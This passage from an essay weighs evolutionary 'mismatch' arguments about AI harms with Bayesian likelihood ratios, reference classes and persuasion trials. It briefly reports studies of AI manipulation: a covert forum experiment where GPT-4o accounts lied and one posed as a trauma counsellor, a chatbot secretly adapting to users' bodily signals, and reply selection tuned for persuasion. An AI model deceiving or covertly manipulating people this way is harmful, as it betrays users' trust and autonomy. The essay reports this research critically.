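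The same calculation works with counts. Of 1,000 technologies, 100 are harmful and 900 are not. The story fits 95 of the harmful ones and 720 of the others. If all we know about AI is that the story fits it, then AI is one of these 815 technologies, 95 of which are harmful.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* makes an argument of this kind. It says that information now arrives faster than most people can process, which weakens epistemic vigilance and causes overload, fatigue and apathy. Its example is people's indifference to protecting their personal data. But people may ignore privacy notices because the notices are long and refusing them means losing the service. Critics could also have made the same complaint about the speed of information when the telegraph was introduced.

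Now suppose that researchers have tested a specific mechanism, for example by showing in a randomized trial that one feature of a companion app makes users withdraw from their friends. Suppose they would find such an effect for 60 percent of harmful technologies and 10 percent of harmless ones, where the result might be a fluke or the effect too weak to matter. The likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 9, and the estimate rises to 40 percent.

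A real test can also lower the estimate. If researchers look for the mechanism and don't find it, the estimate falls from 10 percent to just under 5 percent.

Nobody knows how often mismatch stories fit harmful and harmless technologies, but the result doesn't depend much on the guess. Even if the story fits every harmful technology, the ratio can reach 2 only if it fits no more than half of the harmless ones. That would raise an estimate of 10 percent only to 18 percent. The starting estimate matters more. A tested mechanism with a ratio of 6 would raise an estimate of 1 percent to about 6 percent.

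It is also easy to count the same argument more than once. Someone who reads ten essays that make the same mismatch argument and multiplies the odds by 1.19 each time will go from 10 percent to 38 percent, almost as far as the tested mechanism would justify, even though the other nine essays add almost no evidence to the first. And anyone who chose 10 percent partly because human minds evolved without AI has already counted the argument.

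### What measurement leaves for evolution to explain

One piece of evidence screens off another if, once the first is known, the second provides no more information about the hypothesis (LessWrong, *screening off*). *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Without more information, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if someone explains the evidence in full, a listener can judge the explanation and has much less need to know who gave it.

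Before anyone has measured how AI affects people, an old and powerful instinct is some reason to expect a large effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues have measured how much a short conversation with an AI changes political opinions, and found a shift of about 13 points out of 100. That figure would be the same if people had learned the response at school instead of inheriting it.

This applies only to what the trial measured, which was how British adults responded to one text conversation. The origin of the response might still help to predict whether the effect will last, whether it will appear in other settings, and whether people can learn to resist it. As researchers measure these too, the origin becomes less useful for predicting them. Researchers already know that most of the effect on opinions fades within months, and that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, as in *Toward Meaningful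 Transparency for AI Chatbots*, works across 15 areas of policy. They know much less about people in societies with very different schooling.

Evolutionary arguments could be most useful in predicting whether people can unlearn a response, and psychologists have tested that idea on fear. In a typical experiment, people see a picture followed by something unpleasant, such as a mild electric shock, until the picture alone frightens them. They then see the picture many times without the shock, and the fear fades. The psychologist Martin Seligman argued that evolution prepared people for certain fears, which they should learn faster, lose more slowly, and keep even when told there is no danger.

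*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that people seem to learn fears of snakes, spiders and angry faces faster than fears of neutral objects, and to lose them more slowly. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes the support for Seligman's theory as varied. Even the favourable results show only that such fears fade more slowly. Inferring that training will not work because a response evolved is therefore uncertain even for fear of snakes, and more so for responses to fluent text, which is much less likely to have shaped human evolution.

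Macrine makes a similar prediction about AI. She hypothesizes that people treat fluent conversation as a sign of a mind because, for most of human history, only living, vulnerable beings could converse fluently. If she is right, how much people treat a chatbot as a person should depend on the signals it gives rather than on what they believe about it. She concludes that redesigning chatbots will work better than educating users.

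This prediction is useful because it can be tested. Researchers could teach half of the participants how chatbots work, and separately give half of them a chatbot with fewer human-like signals. If the teaching changed people's responses as much as the redesign did, Macrine would be wrong. If only the redesign worked, she would be right about the remedy, though the response could still be learned rather than evolved. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* doesn't settle the question, because people can become harder to persuade and still talk to the chatbot as if it were a person.

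*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) offers a more hopeful hypothesis. Like Maynard, it suggests that AI text may not trigger people's usual checks, but it also proposes that people who recognise the limits of their own knowledge start checking sooner. If so, the weakness varies from person to person, and teachers may be able to reduce it.

### Which past warnings to count

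When nobody has measured an effect, people often look at past warnings. They choose a set of cases, called a reference class, and use the share that ended badly as a starting estimate. But AI belongs to many classes at once. A companion app, for example, is a new medium, a consumer product, a source of comfort, and a business that may profit from keeping people talking. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it, and argues that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability.

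Two accounts of past warnings show how much the choice of comparison matters. According to *Avoiding Irrelevance*, early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved exaggerated once most people used it. The European Environment Agency came close to the opposite conclusion about environmental and health risks. PreventionWeb reports that the agency examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones, which Irish Environment lists as swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about 30 of the other cases, the scientific evidence showed a real risk.

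The European Environment Agency's count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not mean that 95 percent of warnings are right. According to an article on Cambridge Network, the agency counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low, so a baseless scare that regulators ignored could not qualify. The agency also says that most of the case studies in its reports are of early warnings that nobody acted on. Collections of media panics have the opposite bias, because a panic makes a good story only if it now looks silly.

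Memory can badly distort the track record of warnings. Suppose 20 out of 100 warnings were right. If people remember 80 percent of the correct warnings, because the damage is still around them, and 20 percent of the mistaken ones, they will recall 16 of each and think warnings are right half the time. If they instead remember 20 percent of the correct warnings and 80 percent of the mistaken ones, because the mistaken ones are funny, they will recall 4 successes and 64 failures and think warnings are right about 6 percent of the time.

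The best comparison class for the mismatch argument is predictions that relied on claims about evolved minds from the start. Three of those discussed earlier are old enough to judge: that viewers would take television characters for friends, that centrefolds would make men love their partners less, and that people would automatically treat computers as people. None clearly succeeded. But if such predictions came true half the time, three in a row would still fail one time in eight, so this is only a mild reason for doubt. Including the warnings about cigarette advertising would improve the record, but campaigners made those without using evolutionary reasoning.

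People often call this kind of reasoning the "outside view". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the term because people use it for many different methods, only one of which involves counting how often similar events occurred. "AI is like television" is an analogy, and its strength depends on whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

### How AI differs from a broadcast

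AI can converse, adapt to each person, and learn which replies work, whereas a television advertisement is the same for every viewer and cannot answer questions. If these differences make AI much more persuasive, the small effects of advertising are a poor guide to the effects of AI.

Conversation does seem to make AI more persuasive. In 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same AI model, by 41 percent with one model and 52 percent with another. The gain was about three points out of 100 in each case. Argyle and colleagues, however, found little benefit from interaction. Conversation may persuade more because it contains more information than a short message. In the contest with the debaters, the AI that had to write short, slow messages kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted one but shifted their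 opinions by four points less, so taking turns is not enough to explain the advantage.

The evidence that AI persuades better by adapting to each person is weaker. In the 2025 trials, giving the AI details such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the wider findings as conflicting. In one set of political experiments, personalization was the most effective strategy, but only in an analysis the researchers devised afterwards.

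Reacting to a person during the conversation might matter more than having a profile of them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adapted to signals from users' bodies. With this adaptation, the odds that someone moved toward the chatbot's position were about three times as high. But the study covered only 96 conversations, the plausible range ran from 1.5 to 6.8 times, and it did not establish how the adaptation worked. None of these experiments gave the AI the months of private conversation that a long-term companion has.

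Optimizing models to persuade people has had a measurable but modest effect so far. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights, but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. It also raised a small model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model, so a group without much money could build a good persuader. When the second model also had personal details, the extra gain was under a point. So there is good evidence that models can be optimized to persuade people in general, but little that they can be optimized against each person.

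AI may have less influence than a broadcast in one respect, because a chatbot has to get a reply before it can persuade anyone. The trials paid people for their attention. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent of those targeted responded. Even if every respondent had shifted by 13 points, the average shift among targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. He also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, and that the polls then underestimated the Democrats. The polling error is weak evidence that the advertisements had little effect, since polls can be wrong for many reasons.

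Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to such real-world results than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. But he also describes a laboratory-style test that may have understated the danger. When contractors rated arguments like those posted on a debating forum, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In a covert experiment on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Its accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules keep most experiments from testing this kind of persuasion.

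The broadcast record is therefore a reasonable guide to AI-made advertisements and unwanted messages, but a poor guide to assistants and companions that people choose to consult every day.

None of these differences depends on how human minds evolved. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without exploiting any flaw in people's reasoning, by finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever controls the AI, then showing the user true evidence that they would gain. He compares this to a financial market maker, who profits from trades that also suit the buyer and the seller. Perfectly rational people would accept such offers, and the AI or its owner could gain a great deal of influence over many of these exchanges.

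Evolution therefore adds to the case for concern only if it shows that people will be slow to adjust.

### Probability and priority

A small change in probability can still matter if the stakes are high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harm would cost $10 billion and a study has a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem in time to prevent it. If we estimate that the harm has a 10 percent chance of happening, the study is worth $10 million. If a mismatch argument raises our estimate to 12 percent, the study is worth $12 million.

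The mismatch argument changes whether a study is worth funding only if the study costs between $10 million and $12 million. A $5 million study is worth funding without the argument, and a $20 million study is not worth funding even with it. People who say that even a weak argument justifies research are often right that the research is worth doing, but most of the justification comes from the stakes and the low cost.

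The same reasoning applies to other weak arguments, and someone who acts on whichever one they heard last is not being cautious. Mismatch stories about other technologies would compete for the same research money. Some weak arguments support the opposite conclusion, such as the claim that AI companions will relieve loneliness on a large scale and that restricting them will leave people with nobody to talk to.

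*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends people who decline to act on arguments they can't refute. One of its examples is Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Warnings about AI are far more credible than the mugger's promise, but anyone who gives one should still have to defend the probability of the disaster and not rely on its size.

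Research has an advantage over most precautions because it can show which of the competing arguments is right. There is also a case for starting early. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and another researcher say the study of digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle" and is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account. If a trial takes years and researchers wait for strong evidence before starting it, the results may describe a product that people no longer use.

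The evidence needed for a precaution should depend on its drawbacks and on how easily people can reverse it. Removing a companion app's complaints when users say goodbye has almost no downside for them, so modest evidence is enough. Shutting the app down could harm people who depend on it, and a mismatch argument alone is far from enough to justify that.

### Grading a mismatch claim

The following steps put these points in order:

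1. Write the claim so that it could fail. Name the trait, the feature of AI that affects it, the harm, the people at risk and a date by which the harm should appear.
2. Ask how easily someone could make the same claim about a technology that proved harmless. If it would be about as easy, leave the estimate almost unchanged.
3. Look for direct measurements. If a good trial has measured the effect, use its result for the size of the effect and ignore the trait's origin.
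4. Ask what evolution predicts that a learned habit would not, especially about whether training will work. Give credit only for predictions that researchers have tested.
5. Remove anything already counted, including other versions of the same story and evidence that would be just as likely if AI were simply good at arguing.
6. Decide what to do separately, by comparing the stakes with the cost of acting and of being wrong.

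The ratios below are illustrative, and each applies to someone who starts at 10 percent.

| Evidence for the claim | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A general story about evolved minds and modern technology | 1.2 | 12% |
| A named trait and cue, with some indirect support | 2 | 18% |
| A randomized trial in which the cue causes the harm through the trait | 6 | 40% |
| A good trial that looked for this effect and did not find it | 0.44 | 5% |

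A claim with several parts may need a separate grade for each. One example is the claim that warm AI companions make people attached to them and that this attachment damages people's lives. A large randomized trial supports the first part. The same trial found almost no average harm from ten minutes of use a day, which should lower the estimate for light users. No such trial has been run on people who spend hours a day with a companion, so the estimate for them should stay closer to where it started.
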